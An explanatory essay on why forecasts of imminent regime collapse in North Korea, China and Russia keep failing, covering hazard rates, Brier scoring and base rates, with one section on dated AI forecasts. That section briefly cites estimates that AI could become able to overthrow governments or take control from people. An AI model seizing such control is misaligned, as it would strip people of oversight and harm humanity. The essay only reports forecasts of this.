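# Why predictions of imminent collapse keep failing, and what that implies for forecasts of AI catastrophe

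## What is a collapse prediction, and how can its timing be judged?

A collapse prediction is a claim that a government, a state or a company is close to its end. Diplomats, investors and journalists often make such predictions, and other people act on them by selling shares or delaying talks with an enemy they expect to be gone soon. Observers have repeatedly predicted that the governments of North Korea, China and Russia would soon fall, but those governments stayed in power. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) now often predict a similarly sudden and drastic change by a particular date. Whether we can learn anything about these forecasts from failed collapse predictions depends on exactly what the forecasters claimed and how we score claims about timing.

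### Fragility, eventual fall and dated fall

Forecasters often conflate three claims: that something is fragile, that it will collapse some day, and that it will collapse by a certain date.

Calling a country fragile means that, in its present condition, a moderate shock would bring it down. An analyst can check this today by looking at the country's debts, its reserves or the loyalty of its army. Writing about China in Asia Times, the journalist Jan Krikke grants that the strains were real, since property developers defaulted, property prices fell and the population is ageing. Krikke concludes that calling collapse "imminent" has been wrong for 20 years, though calling China "fragile" has not. Fragility doesn't tell an analyst when a collapse will happen, because the shock may not come and the country may have buffers, which are resources or institutions that absorb strain and so delay or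 prevent a collapse.

The claim that something will fall some day is much easier to make. In 2011, a few months into the uprising in Syria, the Israeli defence minister Ehud Barak said that President Bashar Assad "will fall in the end", according to Naharnet's *Ehud Barak says Syrian President 'Will Fall'*. Events can prove such a statement right, but because it sets no deadline, waiting can never prove it wrong. It is also barely informative, since no regime so far has lasted for ever. It is news only because it hints that the end is near, and in the same interview Barak gave Assad perhaps another six or nine months.

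Barak then made several dated claims in quick succession, which the Jerusalem Post's *Wishful thinking or faulty intelligence?* (2012) collected. In June 2011 he gave Assad three to six months. In mid-December he said Assad had weeks left and would be gone before Passover, which began on 6 April. In January he gave the Assad family "no more than a few weeks", and in mid-February he again said "within weeks". On the day of that last forecast, Ronald Burgess, the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency, told a Senate committee, without giving a date for a collapse, that the Syrian regime was cohesive and in a stalemate with its opponents.

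Assad fell on 8 December 2024. *Syrian rebels take over capital* (Shaheen and Sewell, 2024) describes a rebel advance that began on 27 November and took Aleppo, Hama and Homs within days. So Barak was right that Assad would fall but wrong about the date by more than twelve years. People can therefore quote him accurately either to defend him, using his prediction that Assad would fall, or to mock him, using his statements about when.

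A dated prediction, or timing claim, is a statement that an event will happen by a certain date or within a certain period. It is the only one of the three kinds that is refuted if a deadline passes without the event. To be worth scoring, it also needs a probability and a test of whether the event has happened. Barak's "weeks" had neither a number of weeks nor odds, which is part of why he could renew the prediction so often.

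### What counts as a collapse

Here, a collapse means that a regime or state loses effective control, or that a company can no longer carry on its business and pay its debts. The fall of a leader does not by itself count as a collapse.

A regime is the group that governs a country together with the rules by which it governs. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, emphasize the formal and informal rules that determine which group can supply leaders and who influences policy. In Iran, for example, the monarchy remained one regime when it passed from father to son. It collapsed in the 1979 revolution, which replaced it with a new elite of clergy and Revolutionary Guard leaders. When Ali Khamenei later succeeded Ruhollah Khomeini as Supreme Leader, the new regime continued because its rules stayed the same.

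Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime. On their figures, a researcher who counts every change of leader as a change of regime will underestimate the stability of autocracies by about half. A forecaster who correctly predicts a dictator's death or overthrow may therefore not have predicted a collapse.

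Collapses also differ in scope. Lebow and Norman, two scholars of political order, note that when a regime ends, sometimes the whole political order collapses too, as in Libya after Gaddafi, and much less often the country itself breaks up, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia did. "Russia will collapse" could mean any of these three outcomes, which are not equally likely.

### Hazard rates and base rates

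The hazard rate is the chance that something ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. Suppose a regime has a steady hazard of 5% a year. It then has a 95% chance of getting through any one year, and its chance of getting through ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 60%. The median wait, the time by which the regime has an even chance of having fallen, is the number of years after which that product reaches one half:

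ln(0.5) / ln(0.95) ≈ 13.5 years

The average wait is longer still, 20 years, because some regimes with this hazard last a very long time.

If the regime has a steady 5% chance of falling each year, it is more likely to fall in the next year than in any other single year, because to fall later it must first survive until then. At the start, the chance that it will fall in exactly the tenth year is only about 3%. A person asked to name one year therefore does best to name the next one, but will still be wrong 95% of the time. If the regime survives ten years, the median wait from that point is again 13.5 years.

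A regime's hazard rate can rise, fall or stay level as the regime ages, a pattern called duration dependence. If the rate falls, each year the regime survives is a reason to expect more further years than before. If it rises, an older regime is more likely to collapse soon than a younger one.

The 5% here is only an illustration. In practice a forecaster would start from a base rate, which is how often an event happens across a class of comparable cases. The forecaster has to choose the class. Geddes and colleagues list 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, while *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes of every kind from 1789 to 2016. The same country can belong to both classes, and the two may give different base rates.

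### Scoring ten years of forecasts

Suppose two forecasters state, at the start of each year, the chance that a certain regime will fall that year. One always says 50% and the other always says 5%. The regime survives nine years and falls in the tenth. Which forecaster did better?

The usual measure is the Brier score, which comes from Glenn Brier, a weather forecaster at the US Weather Bureau. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which gave a scale from 0 to 2. The version now used for yes-or-no events runs from 0 to 1. The score's main advantage is that, in the long run, forecasters do best by stating the probability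 they really believe. Those who try to beat it by forecasting only 0% and 100%, without the skill to justify such confidence, will get worse scores over time.

The table gives the two forecasters and, for comparison, three others.

| Forecast for each year | Squared gap in each of years 1 to 9 | Squared gap in year 10 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0925 |
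| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5%, then 60% in year 10 | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.018 |

The forecaster who said 5% scores better, at about 0.09 against 0.25, even though they gave the fall the same low chance in the year it happened. The forecaster who said 50% had a much larger error in each of the nine years without a fall, and their smaller error in year ten did not make up for that.

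The winner's better score, though, is not evidence of foresight. Brier showed that a forecaster who repeats one number scores best by repeating the frequency with which the event turned out to happen. Here that is one year in ten, which gives a score of 0.09. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls this the score to beat, and breaks every Brier score into three parts: the uncertainty of the events themselves (here 0.09), a penalty for stating probabilities that do not match the frequencies, and a credit for telling the dangerous years from the safe ones. The penalty is 0.0025 for the forecaster who said 5% and 0.16 for the one who said 50%. Both get zero credit because each gave the same probability every year.

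Only the forecaster in the last row earned any credit, and they could have made some mistakes and still kept it. If they had also said 60% in two of the quiet years, their score would have been just under 0.09, still slightly better than a steady 5%. Those two warnings would have been false alarms, meaning that the period they covered passed without the event. A third false alarm would have raised the score to about 0.13, worse than the steady forecast. Catching the real event can therefore make up for a few false alarms, but not for a long string of them.

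A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. A regime with a true 5% chance of falling each year has a 40% chance of falling within ten years. So one fall in ten years is no evidence against the 5% figure, though it makes the forecaster who gave it look slightly off. Testing the figure would take many regimes.

The Brier score does not test calibration either. Hoessly (2026) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has made a perfect forecast and still scores 0.25. The alarmist above got the same score. A good score may only mean that the events were easy to predict. Comparing scores makes sense when two people forecast the same events, but very little sense when one forecasts Switzerland and the other Syria.

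### What the score leaves out

The row for 0% shows a weakness in the Brier score. Someone who says every year that the regime cannot fall, which takes no work, scores 0.10, hardly worse than the 5% forecaster. The difference shrinks as the event gets rarer. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Her honest advisers sometimes worry about the colour of the lava. Others always say that there will be no eruption, and she promotes them because they are almost always right, until after five hundred years nobody is left who would warn her. At those odds, the expected Brier scores of "never" and of the correct "one in a thousand" differ by only 0.000001.

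Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, thinks this is reason enough to drop the measure. If the true chance of an event is 10%, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 25%, even though the 0% wrongly rules the event out and the 25% is only too high. Jewson would instead multiply together the probabilities that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the ten-year example, this yields about 0.03 for the steady 5%, about 0.001 for the steady 50%, and zero for "never", which now ranks last. Jewson acknowledges that the argument appeals to intuition. The alternative also has a drawback, since a single 0% forecast for an event that then happens reduces the whole score to zero, however good the rest of the record. But both measures rank the steady 5% above the steady 50%.

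Neither measure accounts for how harmful it is to miss the event. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives a medical example in which one patient in five has a disease that is deadly if missed and easy to treat. A test that finds only half of the sick but seldom alarms the healthy gets a Brier score of 0.14. A test that finds 95% of the sick but wrongly alarms half of the healthy gets 0.41, which is far worse, though a sensible doctor would prefer it. The paper's remedy is to decide first how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of 5% or more is in effect judging a missed case to be 19 times as bad as a needless treatment.

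The same reasoning applies to the regime. Suppose we count a year's precautions as a loss of 1 and being caught unprepared as a loss of 19. Someone who takes precautions whenever the forecast is 5% or higher will take them every year, whichever of the two forecasters they listen to, and will waste 9. Someone who listens to "never" loses 19. If being unprepared is a loss of only 5, precautions make sense only above about 17%. Following the alarmist then wastes 9, while someone who hears 5% and does nothing loses 5. A low probability can therefore be a good warning if the listener knows what is at stake.

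### What the AI forecasts claim

Forecasts about AI date at least four different events, and people often quote them as though they were one.

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the range of mental work that people can do, but people differ on how much of that range it must cover and how well. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, cites an early definition by Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. That ability is a matter of degree, so the definition can't fix the day AGI arrives. Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has since proposed a scale, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal" AGI handles the mental tasks that most people typically perform. "Full" AGI covers everything up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies,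 and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. A forecast of "AGI by 2029" can therefore be right on one definition and wrong on another.

Takeoff is a period in which AI capability grows much faster than before, usually because AI helps to build its successors. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, explains the extreme version, the intelligence explosion, in which smarter AI gets ever faster at making itself smarter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to produce so much progress in one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.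 A forecast can date the start of such a process or its end. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the full automation of coding as a milestone for the start, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, as a milestone for the end.

Economic disruption means that AI takes over enough paid work to push employment, wages or output far off their previous course. Full automation is the extreme case. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, but also gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. His opponent in the debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts that chance above 50%. Counting from the end of 2026, a constant chance of about 5% a year would produce a median of 2040. Erdil does not say that the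 chance is constant, but if it were, a few years without full automation would be only weak evidence against his forecast. Most of the recent forecasts of AI progress have so far been too slow rather than too fast, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Catastrophe, finally, means that AI takes control away from people, or does harm from which humanity could hardly recover. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, sees a 1 in 3 chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nothing slows the current path, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds a 50% chance, with no date, that things end disastrously if developers press ahead as fast as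 they can. The dated claim is about what an AI could do and doesn't predict that it will do it. The claim also lapses if development slows down. If development continues at full speed and no such system appears within the year, the result will be the one Christiano thought more likely, at 2 in 3.

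## What became of predictions that North Korea, China and Russia would collapse?

The governments of North Korea, China and Russia have outlived decades of predictions that they would fall. Kim Jong Un, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin were still in office in autumn 2026, when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, released podcasts on Kim's trip to China and on a summit of Xi, Putin and Donald Trump, according to CSIS's *Victor Cha* page. Most of the forecasters were right that these countries were in trouble but wrong about how the trouble would bring down the government.

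### North Korea

In June 1990, soon after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, the political economist Nicholas Eberstadt published an op-ed called "The Coming Collapse of North Korea". Kim Jong Il succeeded his father in 1994, and the next year Eberstadt wrote that there was no reason to expect Kim's reign to be "either stable or long". Kim ruled for 17 years, until his death.

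Eberstadt reviewed forecasts of North Korea's collapse in a 2004 article for the Hoover Institution. Forecasters had expected that without Soviet aid the country could neither make nor import what it needed, and that people would eventually be unable to trade their work for food. Much of this happened. Imports fell from nearly $3 billion in 1990 to under $1.2 billion in 1998, and a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million. But Eberstadt had also assumed that the government could not pay for more imports, and this proved wrong. Imports roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, though exports still earned less than $1 billion a year. Foreign aid and sales of drugs, weapons and counterfeit money helped cover the gap. The United States alone gave over $1 billion in aid between 1996 and 2002.

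Eberstadt suggests that North Korea may have been a case of "imminent, but averted" collapse, and gives the Ottoman Empire as an earlier example. In March 1915 a British and French fleet attacked the straits leading to Constantinople. The Ottoman government was sending its archives and gold to safety, and its guns had almost run out of armour-piercing shells. Then mines sank several ships, the admiral did not resume the attack, and the empire lasted until 1922–23. Someone who had predicted its fall that week would have had good grounds and still been wrong. The idea is sound, but anyone whose prediction fails can appeal to it, and Eberstadt concedes that nobody can check it for North Korea until the country's archives open.

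Experts advising the US government were hardly more accurate. The CIA's *Exploring the Implications of Alternative North Korean Endgames* (1998) records the views of a panel of officials and academics. Their estimates of how long North Korea could muddle through ranged from two to ten years, and most doubted that its "current deteriorating status" could last beyond five. The panel also noted that the regime might survive, because it needed only about $300 million more a year in foreign currency and its neighbours feared a collapse enough to help prevent one. The majority was literally right, since the decline stopped within five years. But it stopped because more supplies came in from abroad, and the panel had expected too little aid to make a difference.

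A 1996 article was titled "No Way Out: North Korea's Impending Collapse". Nine years later its author protested that the editors had chosen the title, and that the text had only called it a real possibility that Kim Jong Il would be "on the way out in the next few years". But the author admitted that the argument as a whole pointed towards Kim's fall. The article had also said that Korea would unite whether the North changed suddenly or gradually, which left no room for the regime to survive. The historian Andrei Lankov has been franker. He felt certain in the early 1990s that the regime would collapse after the death of its founder, Kim Il Sung, and planned his life around that expectation, according to History News Network's *A historic moment for N. Korea watchers*.

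When Kim Jong Il died suddenly in December 2011, Victor Cha, a former director of Asian affairs at the White House, wrote in the New York Times that the regime would collapse "in the next few weeks or over several months", according to Burton's *Kim Jong-un's decade in power*. Cha argued in *Kim's Death is Watershed Moment for North Korea* that any expert would until then have named the leader's sudden death as the most likely trigger for a collapse. That trigger had now occurred, and the heir, Kim Jong Un, was young and inexperienced, but the elite did not turn against him. Kim purged possible rivals, had his uncle and half-brother killed, and stayed in control.

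Cha's later forecasts were looser. *Divergent forces in NK fomenting crisis* (Kim, 2012) reports that by March 2012 he was predicting that the next American and South Korean presidents would have to deal with a crisis in North Korea, a much weaker claim than collapse. In January 2021 Cha warned that under sanctions and closed borders the economy could not survive "for another year or longer", and compared its state with the famine of the 1990s. 38 North's *The Fallacy of North Korean Collapse* (2021) objected that he had looked only at the size of the shocks and ignored reforms that had made the country better able to cope with them. In April 2026 Cha argued for a "cold peace" with North Korea (Cha, 2026), which makes sense only if the regime is going to last.

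In June 2015, a former member of the US National Security Council staff predicted in RealClearWorld's *Doomsday* that North Korea would be "gone within a decade", while acknowledging that people who had predicted an imminent collapse had always been wrong. North Korea still existed when that decade ended in June 2025.

Thae Yong-ho, a North Korean diplomat who defected in 2016, said in January 2017 that Kim Jong Un's "days are numbered". He also spoke of reunification within five years, though as a goal he was working towards rather than a forecast, according to The Diplomat's *The Long History of Predicting North Korea's Collapse*. Thae expected news from abroad to turn people against the regime until they rose up. Foreign media did get in, and surveys of defectors suggest that perhaps half of North Koreans regularly consume it, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West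 Point. But private doubts rarely bring down a government whose security forces remain loyal. The essay notes that about half of the Soviet Union's urban population listened to Western radio from the 1960s onward, and the Soviet state lasted until 1991.

### China

Gordon Chang, a lawyer and commentator, published *The Coming Collapse of China* in 2001 and gave the Communist Party five or ten years. *China and the WTO* (2002), a review of the book, explains how he expected this to happen. China was joining the World Trade Organization, which would let in more imports. Inefficient firms would lay off workers, and mass unemployment would lead to a political crisis. The layoffs had already begun, but no political crisis followed. Over the next two decades, household incomes more than quadrupled, according to Asia Times.

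At the end of 2011, Chang admitted that his prediction of China's collapse had been wrong but argued that it was off by only one year, according to Wikipedia's article on *The Coming Collapse of China*. After 2012, he moved the date again, to 2016.

The economist Nouriel Roubini, who had foreseen the financial crisis of 2008, warned in 2011 that China had a meaningful chance of a "hard landing", a sudden and severe slowdown, some time after 2013. He cited runaway debt and infrastructure that nobody needed. In 2015, when many other commentators had adopted this view, Roubini dropped it and predicted a "bumpy landing", in which growth would slow without a general breakdown. Even a hard landing would have been far less severe than the fall of the regime, which Chang had predicted.

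In March 2015, David Shambaugh, a leading scholar of Chinese politics, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that "the endgame of communist rule in China has begun," as Levine (2015), in *Is China Cracking Up*, reports. Shambaugh's evidence was that rich Chinese were moving their money and families abroad, that Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption was making enemies, and that the government was cracking down on dissidents. A reply from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, accepted most of these facts but disputed Shambaugh's conclusion, on the grounds that money had been leaving since the 1980s and the urban middle class liked the anti-corruption campaign. Shambaugh set no date, but the Communist Party is still in power more than eleven years later.

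The strategist Peter Zeihan has argued for more than a decade that an ageing population and dependence on exports will bring down China's economy and political system. China is ageing and faces more trade barriers, but its firms have responded with automation and more advanced products. Financial trouble has not spread as many analysts expected either. When the property developer Evergrande defaulted in 2021, commentators compared it with Lehman Brothers, the American bank whose failure spread panic in 2008, but China's state-owned banks and officials contained the damage.

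### Russia

*Russia Is Finished*, the May 2001 cover story in The Atlantic, mainly predicted decline, though critics still cite it as a classic failed prediction of collapse. Tayler (2001) wrote that Russia would "within a few decades" matter no more to the rest of the world than any poor country with rich resources. Tayler thought Russia might break up, but that "a long, slow, relatively peaceful decline into obscurity" was more likely.

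A few decades have not yet passed, but parts of the forecast already look wrong. Tayler expected economic failure and a shrinking population to stop Russia from being a serious threat abroad, but it has since invaded Ukraine. He also dismissed talk of an oil-fuelled boom as "irrational exuberance", but the boom came. Tayler correctly foresaw that Putin would concentrate power and control the media. He expected a stronger state to speed up the country's ruin, but it has so far kept the regime in place.

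After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, some forecasters expected sanctions to cause the collapse that demographic decline had not. President Biden boasted that sanctions had reduced the ruble "to rubble", and in March the economist Anders Åslund published a column on how Russia's economic collapse showed that sanctions work. *How "the Blob" Gaslighted Itself* (Storyev, 2026) cites both as examples of premature confidence. By the end of March the ruble was recovering. Sanctions hurt Russia, but they didn't lead to a lasting economic collapse or an uprising.

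In 2026 commentators were again predicting a collapse of the Russian army or a coup in Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Reports of Russia's Collapse Are Greatly Exaggerated*. The article concedes that the economy was slowing and that bombs were falling on Russian cities. Storyev answers that Russia is "nowhere close to collapsing" because its economy has withstood the sanctions and its army has adapted. The two articles share whole passages, so they are better counted as one opinion than two. "Nowhere close" is also a claim about timing with no stated period or probability, and a sudden coup could embarrass Storyev as Kim Jong Un's survival embarrassed Cha.

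### Moving the date and changing the view

When a deadline passes, a forecaster can set a new one or reconsider the forecast. The table shows what five of them did.

| Forecaster | First forecast | Deadline | Outcome | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eberstadt | 1990: North Korea will collapse | None | Regime survived | Examined the error in 2004, but still thought an economic collapse possible |
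| Chang | 2001: China's regime will collapse | 2006 to 2011 | Party still in power | Moved the date to 2012, then 2016 |
| Roubini | 2011: China may have a hard landing | After 2013 | Growth slowed without a crash | Dropped the forecast in 2015 |
| Cha | 2011: North Korea's regime will come apart | Weeks or months | Kim Jong Un kept control | Gave looser warnings in 2012 and 2021; argued for a "cold peace" in 2026 |
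| Zeihan | Since before 2016: China's economy and political system will collapse | Several | Neither has collapsed | Moved the date and kept the conclusion |

Moving the predicted date back can be reasonable, because if the risk of collapse is the same every year, the expected wait never gets shorter. But a regime's survival is also evidence about how high that risk is. Suppose an analyst in 2001 thinks two views of a regime are equally likely. On the first, it has a 50% chance of falling within any five years. On the second, it has a 2% chance of falling each year. Together these imply about a 30% chance that it falls within five years. If the regime is still there ten years later, the analyst should give the first view about a 23% chance of being right, because if that view were true, the regime would have had only a 25% chance of lasting that long. The analyst can still expect the regime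 to fall eventually, but the chance that it falls in the next five years is now about 19%.

In 2001, Gordon Chang predicted that China would collapse within ten years. In 2011, when it had not, he predicted that it would do so within one year. The second forecast implied a much higher yearly risk of collapse than the first, which only strong new signs of danger could have justified.

Roubini's revision looks better, but revising a forecast doesn't always improve it. Shambaugh argued in a 2008 book that the Chinese Communist Party had studied the fall of the Soviet Union and could adapt. So far, that view has held up better than the one he adopted in 2015.

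### Why the predictions continue

Jan Krikke, writing in Asia Times, gives three reasons why people keep predicting China's collapse: investors, governments and editors welcome the prediction, forecasters face almost no consequences for being wrong, and analysts judge China with models built for Western economies. Krikke and Storyev are both opinion writers who think the West misjudges its rivals, so their explanations need checking against the records.

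Some evidence suggests that wishful thinking influenced these predictions. According to *North Korea's Collapse?* (Wampler, 2006), the former American diplomat David Straub remembered officials and experts visiting the US embassy in Tokyo in the 1990s and predicting that North Korea would collapse within a few months to two years. Straub thought wishful thinking was very common among governments. The Moscow Times makes a similar point about exiled Russian experts, whose careers often depend on the fall of Putin's system.

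But many people who expected North Korea to collapse did not want it to. A State Department memorandum of December 1996 describes how the United States and South Korea had worked together to prevent a sudden collapse because of its military risks and costs. The CIA panel's report was secret, so the panel was not writing to please the public. In *The Long History of (Wrongly) Predicting North Korea's Collapse* (The Atlantic, 2012), the political scientist Jay Ulfelder suggests that fear may have influenced the forecasts instead, because people tend to judge how likely an event is by how much it frightens them. Hope and fear would produce the same forecasts, so these records don't show which mattered more.

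Krikke's main evidence for bias is that the errors all go in the same direction, whereas honest mistakes would go in both. This argument doesn't work for predictions about the fall of a regime. As long as the regime stands, only predictions that it would collapse by a certain date can have failed, so the errors would all go in the same direction even if the forecasters had no bias.

The claim that wrong predictions do forecasters little harm fits the careers of the people involved. Foreign Policy published Chang's new date as soon as the old one had failed. Aidan Foster-Carter, a veteran Korea analyst, said in 2009 that North Korea could "fall at any moment". Two critics quoted by NK News found this no more persuasive than the claim he had made in 1992. The psychologist Philip Tetlock also found that the experts most in demand with the media tended to forecast worse than others. But to show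 that errors do no harm to careers, we would need to know whether more accurate forecasters had better ones, and the lists don't track those forecasters. The errors did have consequences for other people. President Clinton reportedly agreed to a nuclear deal with North Korea in 1994 largely because he expected the regime to end soon. Burton says that similar views persuaded the Obama administration to wait instead of negotiating.

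The third explanation has the best support, because the forecasters often named the earlier collapse they were reasoning from. An analyst writing in 1993 thought that North Korea might collapse as Romania's regime had. Members of the CIA panel compared it with East Germany, and Thae reasoned from the whole Eastern Bloc. *Saving Socialism* (2026) reports that five communist states remained when the Soviet Union fell, and that many Western observers thought their collapse was only a matter of time.

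The leaders of those states had also watched the Soviet Union fall. Eberstadt quotes North Korean party lecture notes from 2002, which warned that socialism would "helplessly collapse", as in the Soviet Union, if people let their guard down against foreign ideas. The CIA panel observed that Kim Jong Il seemed to blame the Soviet collapse on weak leadership and fading ideology. The Soviet collapse therefore gave the other regimes a reason to keep tighter control, which made it a poorer guide to their future. Still, it can be reasonable to predict one regime's fall from another's. In the autumn of 1989, anyone who expected Czechoslovakia to follow Poland would have been right within weeks.

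### What the lists leave out

A list of failed predictions shows that confident experts can be badly wrong, but not how often they are, because it doesn't count all the forecasts people made about these regimes, including forecasts that they would last.

Many observers did expect these regimes to survive. In April 1996 the briefing for President Clinton's meeting with Japan's prime minister said North Korea's survival was not under serious threat in the near term. In 1997 the journalist Selig Harrison thought the country was unlikely to implode in the foreseeable future, though he added that it might erode over five to ten years if American policy did not change. In 2001 Chang wrote in *Chang's Reply* that the consensus was that the Chinese regime would survive, so his book expressed a minority view when it appeared. On North Korea, however, those predicting collapse may have been the majority,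 since NK News reports that most Korea watchers in the early 1990s thought the country was ripe for an overthrow.

Brookings' *Kim Jong-un's Shaky Hold on Power in North Korea*, from December 2011, called a collective leadership ruling in the family's name the most likely outcome. That was wrong, but it doesn't belong on a list of failed collapse predictions. Such lists also leave out the successes of the people on them. According to *Cursed land*, on Johnson's Russia List, Zeihan predicted in 2014 that Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine no later than 2022. In *The Last Hermit*, Cumings mocks the forecasts about North Korea but acknowledges that Eberstadt made his name by documenting falling life expectancy in the Soviet Union several years before it broke up.

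All three regimes were also still standing when the lists were made. The dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote a book asking whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. It would have been an obvious choice for a list of failed predictions in 1985, but the Soviet Union was gone by the end of 1991. Ehud Barak's forecasts about Assad would have looked just as foolish in early November 2024, a month before Assad fell.

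The survival of these regimes counts against the most alarming forecasts. If North Korea had had an even chance of falling in any five-year period, as the majority of the CIA panel implied, it would have had only about a 2% chance of lasting from January 1998 to the end of 2026. With a constant 5% risk of collapse each year, that chance would have been about 23%. Its survival therefore makes the panel's odds hard to believe but is only weak evidence against the lower figure.

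Even the 2% overstates the evidence, since North Korea is on the lists because it survived. If twenty regimes had each independently faced the panel's odds in 1998, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one of them was standing today, and writers would now be collecting the failed predictions about that one. To find out how often such warnings are false, researchers would have to collect forecasts before the outcomes are known and include the regimes that fell.

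## How often do regimes fall, and how well do experts, models and markets foresee it?

Researchers have built such records in two ways. Some have listed every government or leader in the world over several decades and counted how many fell. Others have collected probabilities in advance from experts, volunteers or statistical models and compared them with what happened. This section starts with the counts, because a forecast is impressive only if it beats a guess based on them.

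### How often governments fall

*Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) counts 45 irregular leadership changes in up to 168 countries between March 2001 and March 2014. A change is irregular if a leader gains or loses power in breach of the country's laws and conventions, usually through a coup, an armed revolt or mass protests. The data cover about 26,000 country-months, each being one country observed for one month. The average country therefore had about a 0.17% chance of an irregular change each month, or 2% a year.

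Some of these changes were not collapses. The list includes the resignation of Romania's prime minister, Emil Boc, under pressure from protests in 2012, although Romania's system of government stayed the same. The list also leaves out regimes that ended within the rules, for example by losing an election and accepting the result. Removing the first group would lower the 2% and adding the second would raise it, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often regimes fall.

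The average also combines countries with very different rates. The 45 changes happened in 31 countries, 11 of which had more than one. Guinea-Bissau had four. More than 130 countries had none in the thirteen years.

For dictatorships, Geddes and colleagues give yearly rates of regime failure, which is closer to what collapse means here. About 2% of monarchies fell each year, compared with about 13% of military regimes, which they define as governments where other officers can restrain the leader. If those rates held steady, a monarchy would have an even chance of lasting 34 years and a military regime an even chance of lasting five. Across all types, dictators lasted about seven years on average. Their regimes lasted about 14, which corresponds to a steady risk of about 7% a year.

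In 1998, most of the CIA's panel implied that North Korea had an even chance of collapsing within five years, which works out at about 13% a year. The panel was in effect treating North Korea as being as fragile as a military junta, which was pessimistic but not absurd for a country that had just been through a famine.

Victor Cha's forecast of December 2011 was much bolder, since it gave the regime weeks or months. He had a reason to raise the odds: *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) notes that the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in his own hands is especially likely to cause a crisis. But a crisis need not end in collapse, and Cha could be confident of a collapse within months only if the risk was far above the yearly rate for any type of regime in these data.

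### A model with four variables

A base rate treats every country in a class alike. In 2010, Goldstone, Bates and colleagues made a well-known attempt to do better. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, they tried to predict outbreaks of instability two years ahead. They worked for the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. They defined instability as civil war, mass killing by the state, or an "adverse" change of regime, such as the overthrow of a democracy or the breakdown of central authority. Between 1955 and 2003 they found 141 outbreaks in about 7,500 country-years, a rate of 1.9% a year.

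They borrowed their method from medical research on rare diseases. For each outbreak, they looked up what the country had been like two years earlier. They then picked at random three countries from the same region that had stayed stable around that time, and searched for the facts that best separated the troubled country from the other three. Four variables turned out to be enough:

- the type of regime
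- the infant mortality rate
- whether four or more neighbouring states had armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminated against a minority

The model uses these variables to score each country, and countries that score above a threshold get a warning. The researchers set the threshold so that the model had the same error rate for countries that were heading for an outbreak as for those that were not. It classified just over 80% of each group correctly.

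The type of regime mattered most. The riskiest countries were partial democracies split between factions that refused to compromise, with odds of an outbreak more than 30 times those of full autocracies. Full autocracies, where the paper places both North Korea and China, were about as safe as full democracies. Adding inflation, recession or public debt to the model's four variables did not improve its forecasts, which weakens the case of commentators who expected economic trouble to bring down the government in Beijing.

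The paper's definition of instability makes autocracies look more stable than they were, because it leaves out peaceful transitions to democracy. The end of communist rule in Poland or Czechoslovakia, for example, does not count as instability.

The model is also better at identifying fragile countries than at predicting when instability will start. Goldstone and colleagues reran the analysis with data from one year before each outbreak, and then from four years before. The model did slightly better with the one-year data, and was still right about 75% of the time with the four-year data. If it had been detecting signs of an approaching crisis, its accuracy should have dropped much more over those extra years.

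### Why most warnings are false

An accuracy of 80% sounds as if four warnings out of five should come true. They don't, because so few countries are heading for trouble. Take an invented example in which 4% of regimes fall within two years, and a model that is right about 80% of the regimes that will fall and 80% of those that won't. Out of 1,000 regimes, 40 will fall, and the model gives a warning for 32 of them. But it also gives a warning for a fifth of the 960 that will survive, which is 192. The chance that a warning is true is therefore

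0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.96) = 32 / 224 ≈ 14%

or about one in seven.

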